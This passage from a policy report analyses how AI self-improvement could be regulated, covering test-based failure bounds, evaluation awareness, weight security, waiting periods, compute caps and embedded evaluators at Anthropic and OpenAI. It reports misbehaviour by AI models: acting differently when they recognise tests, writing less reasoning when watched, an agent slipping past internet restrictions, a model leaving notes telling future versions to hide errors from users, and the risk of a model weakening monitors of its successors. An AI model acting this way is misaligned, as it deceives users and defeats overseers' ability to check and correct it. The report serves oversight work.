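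The number of tests can also be misleading. If evaluators make 3,000 tests by changing the names and details in 30 basic scenarios, the results may be little more informative than 30 independent tests, which give an upper limit of about 10%. The calculation also applies only to situations like those tested. A model that behaves well in hour-long tasks may behave differently after working for a week with thousands of copies of itself, as the agents in an AI research programme might.

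### When models recognise tests

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

To see the effect on the evidence, suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Those tests provide no information about its behaviour the rest of the time. Evaluators might also overlook some failures in the remaining tests, for instance because the model cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning. The upper limit on the failure rate in real use then becomes approximately

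3 / (n × u × d)

Here n is the number of tests without an observed failure, u is the share of tests that the model does not recognise as tests, and d is the chance that evaluators notice a failure when one happens. The table gives the results for 3,000 tests.

| Tests not recognised (u) | Failures noticed (d) | Upper limit on failure rate | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
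| 50% | 100% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 20,000 |
| 0% | Any | No limit | Up to 1,000,000 |

If a model recognises half of its tests, running twice as many compensates only if the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of all the tests. A scenario that offers a model the chance to take over a company's servers may look much more artificial than an ordinary programming task. The model could then recognise half of all tests but nearly all of those about the most serious dangers, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

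Evaluators also need to know u and d. They can estimate how often a model recognises tests by reading its reasoning, but the estimate will be too low if the model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it there. They can estimate how many failures they miss by planting examples of misconduct and counting how many the monitor catches. Real misconduct may be harder to spot than the planted kind, especially if the model is trying to hide it. When a model's reasoning is less informative, monitors therefore catch less misconduct, and developers are less sure how much the monitors catch. Monitors can still watch what the model does, so some protection remains even when its reasoning is of little use.

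A model that recognises tests may behave just as well when it believes nobody is watching, but evaluators cannot tell this from the tests it recognises. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that blocks only models proven to be dangerous would have allowed the release, while a rule that requires developers to demonstrate safety would have stopped it unless OpenAI could make its case another way, for example with strong containment. The bar therefore needs an explicit rule for inconclusive evidence. OpenAI's proposed limit on test recognition, which it published less than a month after releasing Astra, would be one such rule.

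### Security and interpretability

A safety bar could also include requirements that do not depend on how the model behaves in tests. The most developed of these is protecting the model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitors, remove its safeguards and use it to build a successor, regardless of the thresholds the developer must meet. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore assumes that the weights have not leaked.

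In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American AI companies. He suggests that Congress could require companies to fix this before they train more powerful models, and he expects wide support in both parties. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei would have outside testers try to breach the security around both weights and algorithmic secrets. The secrets matter because a rival who knew how Anthropic trains its models could build a similar one without stealing any weights.

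Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run partly to improve this protection. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* adds that the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This suggests a thorough search, but a safety bar would have to depend on how many serious problems remain.

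Engineers can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams search the same system separately, one finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the flaws the first team found. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, its 80 imply a total of about 200. The teams have found 140 different flaws between them, which leaves about 60. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for both teams to find. Even so, a regulator could learn more from this exercise than from a count of repairs, and could repeat it after each round of repairs.

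Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might provide evidence that does not change just because the model recognises a test. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants developers to use some of the time gained by pacing to improve interpretability. Researchers can already find patterns inside a model that correspond to particular ideas, and can strengthen or weaken some of them to see how the model's behaviour changes. They cannot yet account for everything a large model computes, so failing to find a hidden aim does not show that there is none. The practices that The Indian Express lists from OpenAI's guidelines do not depend on interpretability.

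Interpretability could still become part of a safety bar gradually, if developers measured how well it works. For example, one team could train 20 models with hidden aims, and another could try to find the aims without knowing what they were. If the second team found all 20, the same calculation as before would show with 95% confidence that the method finds at least 86% of such aims. That would be useful evidence in a safety case with other safeguards, but it would leave up to a 14% chance of missing an aim, and perhaps more for aims that nobody had planted.

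### Whether any developer could pass

Some critics think no developer could honestly pass a safety bar today. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue in remarks reported by Common Dreams that approving models case by case cannot work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear "safety-washing", where companies carry on just as dangerously but with official approval. Lifland doubts that AI's help with safety research will solve the problem within a year or two. On this view, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application, so the honest policy is a ban until the science improves.

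This argument is strongest for full RSI, in which a model builds its successor with essentially no human involvement. A regulator would have to approve a process that will produce models nobody has yet designed, so each finished model counts as a single trial of that process, however many times evaluators test it. If the regulator would accept at most a 1% chance that a serious hidden flaw enters during 20 generations, the chance in each generation would have to be below about 0.05%. To show this from experience alone, the developer would need about 6,000 trained models without such a flaw, and a reliable way to confirm that none had one. No company could do this, so approval would have to depend on a much better understanding of how training shapes a model's aims.

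The leading companies do not claim to have that understanding. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". OpenAI said in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely". A bar for full RSI would therefore work as a ban for now, which both companies could accept. The disagreement is mostly about development that stops short of full RSI. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that Amodei's proposals would still let companies come dangerously close to full RSI and would not stop progress from accelerating sharply.

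Opponents of a very strict bar emphasise what it would prevent. No number of tests can reduce the upper limit to zero, so a bar that required certainty would block every model, including those that might help cure diseases or repair insecure software. It could also block safety research. Amodei values today's models as material for study, and if the next generation has new kinds of flaws, researchers can study those directly only after someone has trained it. Critics of Amodei can answer that present models are far from fully understood, and thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build much stronger ones safely.

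Other critics distrust whoever would apply the bar. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball argued in April that AI poses too many kinds of risk for one licensing body to handle, and that such a body would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure. He would prefer private organisations to verify developers' safety claims. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. These objections do not show that the evidence for going ahead is good enough, and they apply to a badly set bar as much as to a strict one, since a vague standard gives officials more room to favour a company or yield to pressure.

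Much of the dispute depends on whether people could correct a mistake. If a model works under supervision, has limited access and can be shut down, a small measured failure rate may be acceptable, and developers can learn from each failure. If a failure could corrupt later models or escape human control, the same rate might be far too high. A regulator could therefore set a bar for supervised research that developers can meet now, and demand much stronger proof before models direct the research themselves. It would then have to watch for a gradual shift from supervised research to research directed by models.

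Exempting safety research would answer one objection to a strict bar, and Anthropic's trial waiting period includes such an exemption. Mynavi News reports that a new model may work on security and safety during the 14 days if the company has confirmed that it is safe for internal use. But a misaligned model could do particular damage in that role by weakening the monitors or tests that people will use to judge its successors. Exempt research would therefore need its own bar, with people or other systems checking the model's results before anyone relied on them.

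## Waiting periods and other limits on speed

A waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. A waiting period requires much less proof than a safety threshold. To enforce one, a regulator only has to know which models it covers, when each finished training and how the developer has used it since.

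### How a waiting period works

Anthropic's trial rule works as follows, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*:

1. Anthropic finishes training a model and decides whether it advances the frontier. If it does, a 14-day clock starts.
2. The company carries out its checks before internal use. If it approves the model on day 5, for example, staff may use it from then on for security, alignment and other safety work.
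3. Until the 14 days are over, staff may not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable.
4. After that they may, whatever the company has learned about the model, unless it has chosen to wait longer.

The law that Amodei proposes would follow the same pattern, with some differences that Hot Air sets out.

| | Anthropic's trial | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
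| Models covered | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models that are significantly more capable |
| Exempt work | Alignment, security and safety | Probably narrow exceptions for the same kinds of work |
| Who may lengthen it | Anthropic | A qualified agency, by a substantial amount |

In a law, definitions such as when training ends would matter as much as the number of days. A company could use a saved version of a partly trained model for research before the waiting period starts. Developers also often train a finished model further. If each new round of training restarted the waiting period, frequent updates could keep a model out of research indefinitely. If no round did, a company could declare training finished, continue it during the wait and then use a much stronger version.

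"Frontier" is ambiguous too. If it means the best model anywhere, a developer catching up with the leader would not have to wait, and the leader would lose part of its lead each time. If it means the best model the developer itself has trained, every developer would have to wait.

The exemption depends on separating safety research from capability research. If staff use a new model to find mistakes in reinforcement learning graders, the next model would be less likely to learn to cheat, but it would probably also be better at its tasks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety research. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. Anthropic can also drop the rule, since Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps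 experiments, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

An agency that could extend the waiting period without limit could turn it into a pause. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that the regulator was the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. A law could require the agency to explain each extension and set a date for reviewing it.

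### The arithmetic of a minimum interval

Suppose each generation of models takes half as long to develop as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, the next ones take 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, and all later generations would fit within 12 months of the start. A 3-month wait after each generation lengthens the intervals to 9, 6, 4.5 and 3.75 months. Development still speeds up, but the interval never falls below 3 months. The developer would complete eight generations in three years.

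The next table shows how three waiting periods would change the interval between generations, depending on how long development takes.

| Waiting period | Development takes 180 days | Development takes 30 days | Development takes 7 days | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 30 days | 7 days | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 194 days | 44 days | 21 days | 26 |
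| 60 days | 240 days | 90 days | 67 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 270 days | 120 days | 97 days | 4 |

A 90-day wait makes a six-month generation 50% longer and a one-week generation almost 14 times as long. The same wait therefore slows development proportionally more as development accelerates, and the regulator does not have to measure the research speed-up. This is a considerable advantage over a threshold based on speed, given how uncertain METR's estimate for Anthropic was.

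A 14-day wait would do little to slow development, since it would still allow 26 generations in a year. It would also end long before a set of tests that took two months. A 60-day wait would leave just enough time for those tests. The Straits Times reports that Amodei thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay over time.

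Recent releases give some idea of how disruptive a longer wait would be. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. That gap leaves ample room for a 14-day wait but is too short for a 60-day one. However, release dates are weak evidence of when training finished, and Anthropic may not have needed Opus 5.5 to build Mythos 5.2.

The waiting period also limits the number of steps but not their size. With a 90-day minimum, four generations in a year that each doubled software efficiency would produce a 16-fold gain. If each improved efficiency tenfold, the gain would be 10,000-fold. A developer could comply with the waiting period and still produce a model so far beyond its predecessor that 90 days was too short to understand it.

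### When one generation does not depend on the last

These figures assume that each generation depends on the last, so that work on the next model stops during the wait. In practice, older models keep working. The time that a developer really loses is then roughly

W × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

where W is the length of the wait and the two speeds are the pace of research with the old model and with the new one. Suppose the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it twice as fast. In 90 days with the old model, the company does as much research as it could have done in 76.5 days with the new one. The 90-day wait has cost it only 13.5 days. If the new model would have doubled the old model's pace, the wait costs 45 days, and if it would have made research ten times as fast as the old model did, 81 days. The rule therefore does little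 to slow gradual progress and much more to slow a sudden jump.

A developer could also stagger two lines of models. With a 90-day wait in each line, the two could together produce a new model every 45 days, each built by the model before last. The rule would still limit each line to about four rounds of improvement a year, but evaluators would have twice as many models to study.

Developers could also avoid a waiting period by improving their models in small steps. Suppose a law applied the wait to any model that scored at least 5 points higher than its predecessor on a capability index. A developer that improved its model by 2 points at a time would never have to wait. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The third small step would then bring the total gain to 6 points and trigger the wait.

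A narrow reading of "advances the frontier" could have a similar effect. If a company judged the frontier by general ability, it could exempt a model that was exceptionally good at designing and programming AI experiments but ordinary at everything else. That model would be the most useful one for building a successor. A law could apply to any model that sets a new record on AI research tasks, although Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on its best tests of this kind.

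### Limits on computing power and capability

Postponing a training run is the simplest alternative, but it slows progress only once. In the example where all generations fit within 12 months, a six-week delay at the start would move the end to 13.5 months and leave the acceleration unchanged. A delay is most useful for work that must come before training, such as protecting the weights, because a company cannot recover a model once someone has copied it.

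A cap on training compute would last longer. The regulator could fix the maximum size of any single run or let it grow slowly. Suppose the largest permitted run grew by 58% a year, which is tenfold in five years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective computing power would still grow about 4.7-fold a year. Without the cap, a developer that tripled both its computing power and its efficiency each year would gain 9-fold. Under the cap, its effective computing power would double about 70% as often.

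That reduction could disappear if AI speeds up research on algorithms. If efficiency improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the capped developer's effective computing power would grow about 14-fold a year, faster than before the cap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee known as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, who objects to measuring compute alone because efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the current acceleration. A cap would also slow some research on algorithms by an unknown amount, because researchers have to test many new algorithms in large runs.

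Developers could also work around a cap by keeping pretraining below the limit and spending more on reinforcement learning, or by having existing models write better training data. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Amodei's first essay concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". The article adds that a limit on the rate of self-improvement would be even harder to check, because a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. An inspector inside the company would have a much better chance of telling the two apart.

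A more targeted rule would limit the computing power a company gives to automated research, which would still need that power for experiments and training. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* estimates the initial speed-up from automating software research at 2 to 20 times, so progress could accelerate a great deal without such a limit.

Greenblatt's formula, which combines research labour and computing power, gives a rough idea of how strict such a limit would have to be. If AI doubled a company's research labour, the regulator would have to cut the company's computing power for experiments to 43% of its earlier level to keep the pace the same. If AI multiplied the labour by ten, the figure would be 6%. The regulator could instead limit the chips that run the AI researchers, but it would have to keep tightening the limit as more efficient models got more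 work out of the same chips. It would also have to know what each chip was doing, because the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments within a day.

OpenAI's proposal would limit capability directly. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain level of perplexity until their ability to monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. If these are natural logarithms, its average uncertainty about the next piece of text was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a score of 0.76 would be equivalent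 to choosing among 2.1.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw its models develop transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics once the score fell below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. A limit just above that range would at least stop developers from entering it before they could monitor the result.

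Perplexity would be a poor limit by itself. Developers use different test data, as Pachocki acknowledges, and perplexity doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that most of the company's progress between them came from reasoning and training after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, most of that progress could still have happened.

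### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI's August pause shows how much work a stop can affect. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer while the company tested its safeguards in smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Rodriguez puts that hold at a few weeks.

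OpenAI said the new security standards caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Monitoring also increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by an estimated 20%, and this overhead continues after the pause. Staff must now stop an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is false, so further short pauses have become part of ordinary work.

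In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again, after an agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. By 18 November, OpenAI was describing how it trains frontier models without live internet access, which suggests that some of this training had resumed, though it is unclear when and for which models. OpenAI also said that its new requirements slow its releases.

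OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in a separate decision, and the model was not among those whose training it had paused, according to thezvi, who quotes the Wall Street Journal. The company lost a release and some of the work behind it but kept the pretrained base model, which it hopes to train further with reinforcement learning and use to build later GPT-6 models. thezvi thought OpenAI could easily skip a version less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. He suggested that Anthropic, which then had the strongest model, should respond by holding back its next one until a rival caught up.

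Anthropic's delay came earlier, before pretraining. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He says in a footnote that smaller-scale research is continuing and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as saying that holding back models, both inside the company and from customers, has led to "costly delays", but he gives no figure for the cost.

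Anthropic used the delay of its next AI model to move dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before adding a significant new algorithm to training, the company now also assesses whether it is safe and whether people can still monitor models that use it. These assessments could slow progress for longer than the delay, because new algorithms are the source of much of the recent acceleration.

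As of 4 December, the delay and Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models are both still in effect. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The strongest evidence that the delay is real is that Anthropic disclosed it to investors in an October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. The prospectus described the delay as "more than a month" and said the reason was to protect the weights from theft.

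Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, though Tech Trenches points out that funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index. Most of Anthropic's products were unaffected. The company had released its newest models three weeks earlier, and a delay in pretraining reduces sales only when the next model arrives late.

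### The cost to safety research and medicine

In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that limits on AI-assisted research would also slow work that makes AI safer. Companies already use increasingly capable models to monitor agents, strengthen their own security and study alignment. Without that help, Ball says, making AI safe would become far harder and perhaps impossible. He adds that dangerous abilities also have good uses. A model that is better at synthetic biology could speed up medical research, and the software flaws a model finds are ones that attackers could already exploit. Ball wrote this in November, before Amodei proposed the waiting period, so he was arguing against limits on such research in general.

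OpenAI's experience in August gives him some support. When the company moved its paused work to more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment research, which implies that some of that research had stopped too.

A waiting period that exempts safety research avoids most of this harm. Safety researchers could use the new model once the company approved it for internal use, and everyone else could keep using the older ones. But Ball notes that research on alignment and interpretability can also make models more capable. Depending on how strict it is, the exemption would therefore block some useful safety work or allow some capability research.

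Pachocki, who works at the same company as Ball, doubts that safety would keep up if research were unrestricted. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to match how much it could speed up pretraining, where he thinks a rapid series of advances could come as soon as 2027. If he is right, safety research could fall further behind without a speed limit, even while moving faster than ever.

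The waiting period would bar only research on AI itself, so hospitals and drug companies could still use any model. Rodriguez argues that today's models could transform science and medicine even if companies built nothing more powerful, because people have barely begun to use them. The waiting period would therefore not ban medical progress, but it could delay any treatments that depend on models that do not exist yet.

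Amodei does not dismiss the harm of delay, and writes in his first essay that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. How long his proposal would delay a treatment depends on how much each new model contributes to the next. Suppose a treatment needed a model four generations from now. It would arrive about eight weeks later if each 90-day wait set research back by 13.5 days, or about a year later if research had to stop for the whole of each wait.

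## Auditors and embedded evaluators

A developer that has to meet a safety threshold, or keep a new model out of research for 90 days, has a commercial incentive to conclude that it has complied. Outside auditors and evaluators can judge compliance independently, but how useful their judgment is depends on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on what happens if they find a problem.

### What an outside checker does

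If a developer tells a regulator that its monitor catches 99% of attempts by AI agents to escape from a test environment, auditors or embedded evaluators would first examine the test behind that figure. They would either design the escape attempts themselves or make sure the developer's were hard enough. They would ask for the raw results, because a summary can leave out attempts that the developer discarded. They would also interview the staff who respond to alarms, who may know that the monitor fails on busy days, and compare their answers with the logs. Then they would report to someone who can act on the findings.

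What they can examine depends on the gate.

| Gate | What exists to examine | What checkers would verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The previous model, the training tasks, the test environments and the security around the weights | Containment and monitoring work, and the forecast of the new model's abilities is reasonable |
| Before internal use | The new model and the records of its training | The test results hold up, and the model will have only the permissions that the safety case assumes |
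| Before release | The model, its safeguards and the record of its internal use | The safeguards resist misuse, and the developer has dealt with any incidents |
| During a waiting period | Records of which jobs use the new model | Only exempt safety work uses it |

So far, outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Such tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but they reveal little about how the developer trained the model or how its staff have been using it. OpenAI has also asked outsiders to review its testing methods and had subject experts try its models on real tasks from their fields.

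A periodic audit covers the company as well as the model. Auditors read records, question staff and compare what they find with a standard or with the company's own claims. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a limited version of this, since METR mostly judges an argument Anthropic wrote. METR has also tested some safeguards directly. Its *Updates* list two exercises in which evaluators spent three weeks attacking a company's internal monitoring of its AI agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. Both found new vulnerabilities, which is the kind of evidence that a safety case based on monitoring needs.

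If managers switched off a monitor for a week to speed up a training run, an annual audit might miss it, but an embedded evaluator, who stays on site, could hear about it the same day. However, evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. A level describes how much confidence an audit can support, so a very safe company could still have only a low-level audit.

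| Level | What the audit covers | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
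| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out any deception that would change the result | Not yet feasible |

A company has little reason to deceive an auditor if it volunteered for the audit and loses nothing by failing, but it has a strong reason if failing would stop its next training run. A legally binding safety threshold might therefore require audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4, which nobody can provide yet. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for the research needed to make them possible. The co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from these recommendations, but also Dean Ball, who opposes a single licensing body.

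The paper also recommends that audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, return after an incident or a new release, and use automated checks for systems that change daily. An approval at a gate should therefore apply to a particular model with particular permissions, and should end if the developer trains the model further or connects it to more of the company's code.

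### METR's team inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) describes the access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

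The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged communications, and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic fears architecture leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough. Press accounts disagree on whether the exceptions limit what METR can see or only what it can publish. Limits on what it can see would be more serious, because evaluators can warn that a secret matters without publishing it, but may not know to ask about one they haven't seen.

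METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Until METR publishes, the six members of its team must keep what they learn to themselves. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, so the team has fewer colleagues to ask for a second opinion.

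Anthropic does not pay for this work. METR relies on donations, and by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

The reported terms don't specify how long the arrangement lasts or who may end it. Anthropic entered it voluntarily, so it could presumably withdraw, though that would openly break a promise by its chief executive. The terms also don't mention a right to take unredacted findings to a government agency.

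METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. Groups on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Groups on the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

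### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, under which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

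| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader test of monitors awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models; about eight more weeks planned for early 2027 |
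| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to checking a safety case. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not show subversion under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will be able to study the training data, rewards and reasoning traces, and to question saved versions of the models. OpenAI has already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

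OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. It chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors approached by anyone else must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

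Another rule restricts the publication of what employees say. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to get from documents.

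Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. thezvi adds that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, and that this could make other employees nervous about speaking to assessors.

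OpenAI replies that the industry has no standard for embedded evaluation yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. OpenAI also expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step.

The agreements could produce strong evidence about a narrow technical claim, perhaps better than six generalists with office passes would find. But an assessor with a fixed scope will probably miss a problem that nobody listed. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad misalignment survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to study internal incidents. thezvi observes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the first task Amodei gives embedded evaluators. A regulator could learn from Apollo whether training rewards subversion, but not whether OpenAI's staff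 stop work when they cannot clear a serious alert within 30 minutes.

### What the November report could disclose

METR's report on the acceleration of research at Anthropic shows how much a publication rule can matter. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report came from an arrangement that predated the embedded team and was separate from it, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat.

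METR kept the right to publish its broad conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to the German reprint by uncutnews.ch, some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

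The public therefore has to rely on METR's honesty, and also on its judgment more than METR thinks ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. Outside experts could have helped most with this.

McCandlish's argument that the details would help other developers go faster is a better case for secrecy than most companies have. A report on how AI accelerates research could help a less careful developer accelerate its own, whereas a report on a car crash does not help anyone build a more dangerous car. But the secrecy also protected Anthropic's lead in the month it listed its shares, and readers cannot tell which redactions served which purpose.

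Someone who has read the full text can judge whether its redactions are justified. In March, METR (2026) reviewed all five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that disclosing the redacted text would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding. The November terms, by contrast, did not provide for a judgment on each redaction.

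Companies had even more control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier pilot covering several developers. They had no right to approve the text, but each company could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the use of its confidential information. Under such a rule, readers may see only the assessments that companies found acceptable.

| Arrangement | What the company may do | What the evaluator may disclose |
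|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Withdraw silently; redact or anonymise non-public information | METR mentioned only the redactions it thought important |
| METR's acceleration report, November | Redact any non-public information | That redactions exist and whether the findings depend on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Redact narrow categories fixed beforehand | Whether the redactions were justified |
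| Apollo at OpenAI | Redact confidential information, including evidence; decline to confirm what staff said | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |

The embedded team's terms are clearly the best of the four for the public. But they might not have preserved the evidence in the November report, because Anthropic regards details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. It is unclear whether the narrow categories cover those details.

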